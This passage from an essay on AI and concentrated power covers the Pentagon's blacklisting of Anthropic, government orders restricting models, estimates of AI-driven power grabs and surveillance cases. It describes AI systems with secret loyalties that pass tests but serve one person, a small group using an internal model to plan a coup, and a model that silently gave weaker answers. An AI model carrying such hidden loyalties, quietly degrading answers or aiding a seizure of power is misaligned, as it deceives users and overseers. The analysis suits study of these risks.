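American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations but still prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the military used its model, so it relied on a contractual promise.

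In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most of the change but insisted on the two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that he had many other suppliers and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits.

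The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which became formal on 3 March. The Pentagon gave itself a maximum of 180 days to remove Claude and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

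Officials justified the designation partly by citing a fear that the military could lose access to Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

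Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had used the security designation to punish Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from whomever it liked.

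On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reported. That designation rests on a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a company could be a supply-chain risk even without a bad motive if it could change how its product worked. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the court observed that the military could not use systems "trapped in amber". This reasoning would apply to almost any developer that updates its models.

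Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its contract. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The appeals court's ruling leaves the exclusion in force until a court decides otherwise.

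At first, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could easily do without the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also noted that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it. But the Pentagon could move to other models, and Anthropic had many commercial customers. Bove reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation.

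Anthropic's best source of influence was Mythos, a newer capability. It was harder to replace than Claude was for summarising documents, where Claude had rivals. The California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos even as it defended the designation.

### Safety and unchecked power

The safety case for Anthropic's limited release was that it gave software makers a head start over attackers. That head start lasts only while attackers have no equally good model, and it goes mainly to the organisations Anthropic chooses.

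Officials had a similar reason for the June order. Only its safeguards made Fable 5 safer to release than Mythos 5, so a general way to bypass them would have given hackers the stronger model's skills. The government had to act before it knew how broadly Amazon's method would work. But the order also took both models away from people defending computer systems. BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reports that within days security experts asked the government to ease the order.

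The AI researcher Andrew Ng and others complained that restrictions of this kind show unchecked power. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, which Ng founded, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all. It warns that established companies would shape the rules until only a few models could pass. If governments do intervene, it says, they should publish stable standards so that companies know what to meet. The newsletter also discloses that Ng sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the order.

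Anthropic agrees with part of this complaint. In its statement on the order, the company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The order of 12 June met few of those conditions. Officials did not publish it or give Anthropic a detailed reason, and the company had to comply before it could argue its case.

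Anthropic had also imposed a limit of its own. When it released Fable 5, it made the model give weaker answers to some questions about building advanced AI, and the model did not tell users. *Behold Mythos!*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that developers and researchers objected strongly, among them the policy analyst Dean Ball, and that Anthropic changed the limit. Unlike a customer who loses a service, one who unknowingly receives a worse answer may conclude that the problem is hard and not know to look for another service.

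Limits on a customer can also protect other people. If the military had agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance, the people it might have watched would have benefited despite having no say in the contract. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sides with the Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But that claim is less reassuring when the law has not caught up with the technology, as Anthropic argued was the case with surveillance.

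Courts provided some check on the Pentagon, but a slow one. Anthropic waited almost six months to win in California and lost the other case a month later. The June order ended before any court ruled on it. These events fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restriction itself concentrates power, since a handful of company executives and officials decided who could use the most capable security tools.

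### Lasting leverage and substitutes

The two short American cut-offs ended before users could build a replacement. Chinese chip designers went back to Synopsys and Cadence, and programmers went back to Fable 5, so Washington could make the same threat again. To prepare for another cut-off, a company can keep a second model ready, and a government can pay for a domestic supplier. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter predicts that the June order will give other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or look for less restrictive partners.

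A longer cut-off can lead to a partial substitute, as it did with the Chinese company Huawei. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, including chip design software, in 2019. In 2023 Huawei announced that it had worked with Chinese firms to develop tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, a level that leading manufacturers had reached about eight years earlier. American suppliers lost business for good, but they still had the best tools for the most advanced chips.

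Substitutes for hacking skill have appeared much faster. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks after only about five months. A new order against Mythos 5 would therefore hinder a determined foreign user much less than the June order did, although later closed models are stronger.

China's leverage over TikTok lasted longest, partly because China only had to refuse permission for a sale, without taking anything away from viewers. American officials could have let the app close, but about 170 million Americans used it. That made a compromise more attractive, even though most of those users could have switched to another app.

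As the customer, the Pentagon did not need a chokepoint over Claude. By excluding one supplier, it could influence all the others that wanted military contracts, as Henderson warned. That influence may outlast Anthropic's case, since a court has nothing to review when a company drops its objections in private.

Chip design software and TikTok's algorithm provide the clearest evidence about restricting access to narrow systems. In both cases, a government had authority over the tool's very few owners. Face recognition has so many suppliers that no single one is a chokepoint, and only an order from Beijing could cut off a foreign police force from all Chinese suppliers at once.

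## How control of narrow tools compares with other routes to concentrated power

Washington could cut China off from chip design software because American law already gave it authority over the suppliers, and Beijing could hold up the sale of TikTok's algorithm for a similar reason. Each government used a narrow tool to extend power that it already had from political office. Control of general AI, or of the computers that run it, might give power to someone who held no political office.

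### The Forethought estimates

In November 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which attempts to rank the routes by which AI could concentrate power. The paper defines extreme power concentration as fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future. A police chief who can track every citizen of one country would have a great deal of unchecked power but would not meet that definition.

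The overall estimate is about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of both would multiply the two figures and get about 9%. The estimate does not cover a world in which AI stays narrow, so it cannot show how dangerous narrow tools would be by themselves.

Presidents, prime ministers and dictators are involved in more than half of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in. The June order that made Anthropic shut off two models supports this reasoning.

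These numbers are the judgements of one author, nonplus, who combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The order of the routes is easier to defend than the percentages, but it depends on governments having time to react. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). A government might not recognise the danger in time. Christiano also thinks no current alignment approach alone has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, so the assumption behind the 23% may well fail.

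### Why a coup needs people

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in and voted against martial law within hours, partly because the soldiers were reluctant to drag them out.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person, and would then need no human support. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests but serve a particular person once an army or ministry relies on them. And a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

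Developers use their newest models internally before anyone else has them. During this period of exclusive access, a senior official or executive who controlled such a model could run many copies of it to find flaws in government networks, design weapons or plan a campaign against opponents. Nobody outside the project could use an equally good model to detect the plan or repair the flaws. Each success could bring more money, computers or allies, until that person was strong enough to take power openly.

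A narrow system, such as a secret codebreaking program, could give its owner exclusive access to one of these skills. But the argument is strongest when the same small group has all the skills at once, because a group with only a codebreaking program still needs other people to plan and carry out a coup. Leads have also been short for many of the tools whose progress outsiders can observe, and a lead would have to last longer in a slow campaign for power than in a single attack.

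### What a set of narrow systems could do

Someone might try to combine many narrow systems instead of using general AI. These systems could do some of the tasks involved in seizing and keeping power, but not others.

| Step | What narrow systems can do | What people or general agents must do |
|---|---|---|
| Find opponents | Match faces, track phones, score people for risk | Arrest and question them |
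| Watch officials | Flag unusual spending or meetings | Investigate and dismiss them |
| Control information | Rank, filter and delete posts | Decide what to suppress |
| Use force | Guide drones and suggest targets | Hold buildings, guard prisoners, repair equipment |
| Run the state | Score claims and make routine decisions | Handle unusual cases and write policy |
| Adapt to events | Solve well-defined planning problems | Notice that the plan has failed and change it |

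Narrow systems are best at finding and sorting people. General agents could already do some of the office work in the last column, and two governments have said they want this. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of federal government operations to autonomous agents within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These are plans and opinions, and neither covers soldiers. Replacing them would require robots that could search a house or control a crowd without help.

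Narrow tools could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. With 10,000 participants, the chance that nobody exposes it is practically zero. With 1,000 it is 37%, and with 100 it is 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another, but plotters would benefit from needing fewer people long before machines could replace everyone.

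### Watching the officials

An autocrat who still needs officials can use AI to watch them. Gunitsky, a political scientist, explains that dictators usually choose loyal subordinates over able ones, because a popular general or a clever minister is well placed to lead a coup. Their governments perform badly as a result. If software could detect disloyalty, a ruler could appoint more able people with less risk of a coup.

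China tried using a narrow tool called Zero Trust to monitor officials. It compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate. Zero Trust seems to have failed for political rather than technical reasons.

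Gunitsky also argues, with the security writer Bruce Schneier, that automation makes a ruler dependent on engineers. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and what the ruler sees, and few people around the ruler could tell if they delayed an alert during a coup. Many IT specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Kremlin gave those who stayed exemptions from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and it cut their firms' taxes. A regime can train more police fairly quickly, but it cannot easily replace a small group whose work its leaders do not understand.

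Many autocracies would also depend on foreign suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre that the Emirates is building for its AI plans, so American officials could pressure the people who run it. Such dependence would make it harder for an autocrat to replace everyone with AI, at least until AI systems can maintain themselves. It matters less for a government that buys face recognition, because many companies sell it.

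A ruler who uses surveillance also still needs people to act on what it finds. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. In 2025, for example, Hungary's government banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. A very large crowd marched anyway, and the police later said they would not take action against participants.

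Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more worried. Officials who work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate have often protected democracy, and she expects autocrats to use AI to find and remove them unless new laws protect them. Her view is compatible with Lian's because the effect of this surveillance depends on how many people disobey. Software that identifies disobedient officers helps a ruler a great deal if one in a hundred refuses an order, but much less if half of them refuse, because too few are left to arrest the others.

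### Control without autonomous AI

Much of the evidence about AI and political control comes from systems that take no action themselves. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities monitor the Uyghur population by combining biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. PRIO finds that such surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

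A leaked Chinese bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, shows how a risk score could lead to detention. In one week of June 2017, the scoring software, a tool in the strict sense, listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials soon sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those listed.

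The government also needed many staff. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year. Software helped to decide whom to detain, but people ran the checkpoints and the camps. This supports both sides of the argument, because extreme repression was possible without AI agents, but only for a state that could hire and command tens of thousands of people.

Other governments use similar systems on a smaller scale. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Alexander Bastrykin, head of Russia's Investigative Committee, says biometric software has helped his staff search terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects. Some are accused of "extremism", a charge Russia often uses against political opponents.

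Predicting who will cause trouble is less reliable than recognising a face. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. If police lower the risk score at which they act, they catch more organisers but also harass more people who were no threat, some of whom may become opponents as a result. A regime that does not mind detaining innocent people can accept many false alarms, as the figures from Xinjiang suggest.

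Dictatorships have become more durable since digital tools spread. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, cited in Democracy Digest, found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but nearly 25 years in the period since. This is weak evidence about AI, because police had little useful face recognition for much of the second period, and other things changed after the Cold War.

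The same kind of software can give officials too much power in a democracy. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded that many repay large sums. The program was one of several causes, along with harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings. Journalists, members of parliament and lawyers exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The parents could use courts, elections and a free press, but these took years to help them.

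*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. It adds that AI need not surpass people in every field to be hard to control, since fairly limited systems can cause similar problems if institutions use them widely or connect them to important decisions.

### General AI, computing power and office

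Researchers disagree about whether extreme concentration of power requires superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence to dominate everyone else, because AI that improves itself would turn a small lead into an enormous one. The second expects people to lose control of superintelligence. The third expects AI to replace people in many tasks without producing any weapon that lets one country defeat all the others, but still fears mass manipulation and extreme concentration of power. Most of the evidence about narrow tools fits the third group's view best.

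General AI could also weaken ordinary people gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and companies serve human interests largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future America that still holds elections, but where a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters accept this because they are getting rich.

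A few narrow tools could not do this, because the economy would still need most workers. Thousands of narrow systems might replace a large share of them, but a worker who lost one task could move to another until machines could do nearly every task.

Computing power matters mostly because of general AI. A face-recognition system that already covers every camera in a country gains little from ten times as many chips. But someone with a general agent that could do an official's job could use ten times as many chips to run about ten times as many copies of it. A company that controlled enough chips could then rely much less on employees and allies. Power is still far from that concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

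AI can also help people resist. Steven Feldstein argues in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organize, and that leaders now find it much harder to hide corruption. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Both benefits depend on people having access to AI that the government does not control, and on the government having to care what they find, so a Dutch parent would benefit more than a detainee in Xinjiang.

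Narrow tools therefore matter most when they add to the power of people who already hold political office. Suppliers gain much less power from them, because a supplier controls only one step and the customer may find a substitute. General AI could be a far larger source of power than any set of narrow systems, but the power it could give by replacing officials and soldiers is still a forecast, while police use narrow surveillance systems every day.

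### Remedies for each kind of concentration

Governments and companies can respond in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of concentration may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one firm | The buyer's power over citizens |
| Public or open provision | Dependence on any closed supplier | Unequal data, staff and computing power |
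| Access for rivals and oversight bodies | Exclusive access to a capability | Unequal money and legal authority |
| Competition law | Market dominance and unfair terms | Power that does not come from a market |
| Legal limits on use | Officials' power over citizens | Rulers who can ignore the courts |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one company's software would leave two-thirds of the drones unaffected. This works only if the products are independent, because three products built on the same general model might all have the same secret loyalty.

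Releasing a model openly goes further, because users keep their copies whatever the developer does. This suits weather models and most protein models, but it is poorly suited to programs that help design pathogens, since nobody can recall a copy after someone misuses it. Even when a model is closed, others may be able to copy its abilities if anyone can pay to use it. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary does not need to break into military systems if it can learn to imitate the public models they are based on.

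Shared access is a compromise between secrecy and open release. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no single faction has sole access. A parliament's security staff could then use the same hacking model as the intelligence service to look for intrusions into parliament's network. But each additional group increases the risk of misuse. If every organisation with access independently had a 1% chance a year of leaking or abusing a tool, the annual chance of at least one incident would be about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with 200. That risk could be unacceptable for a pathogen-design program. A court that audits a face-recognition system needs only its records and error rates, which are much less dangerous to share.

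Oversight also requires someone who can act on what an audit finds. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that under the voluntary agreement AI companies signed at the White House in September, the companies' own boards oversee the audits, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. A company whose audit found a serious problem could therefore decide for itself how to respond.

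Competition law could stop the developer of a general model from favouring its own products, or block a merger that removes a rival, but it would do little to limit surveillance. Chinese police can already choose among many suppliers of face recognition, and competition among those suppliers probably made surveillance cheaper.

Legal limits on use are the most direct remedy for that problem. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing terrorist attacks. Even then, police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In March 2025, Hungary, an EU member, nevertheless authorised face recognition against people at a banned march, which critics said broke the EU rules. A government that wants to use such a tool may pass its own exception,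 and a court may take years to overturn it.

Engineers could build some limits into the software. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, from the University of Oxford, observes that public-sector AI systems almost never come with safeguards switched on. It calls for more research into privacy protection, explainable decisions, and tools that help people defend themselves against such systems. For example, a face-recognition system might delete every face that does not match a court-approved list, leaving a later government no archive of everyone's movements to search. That government could remove the safeguard, but it could only collect records from then on.
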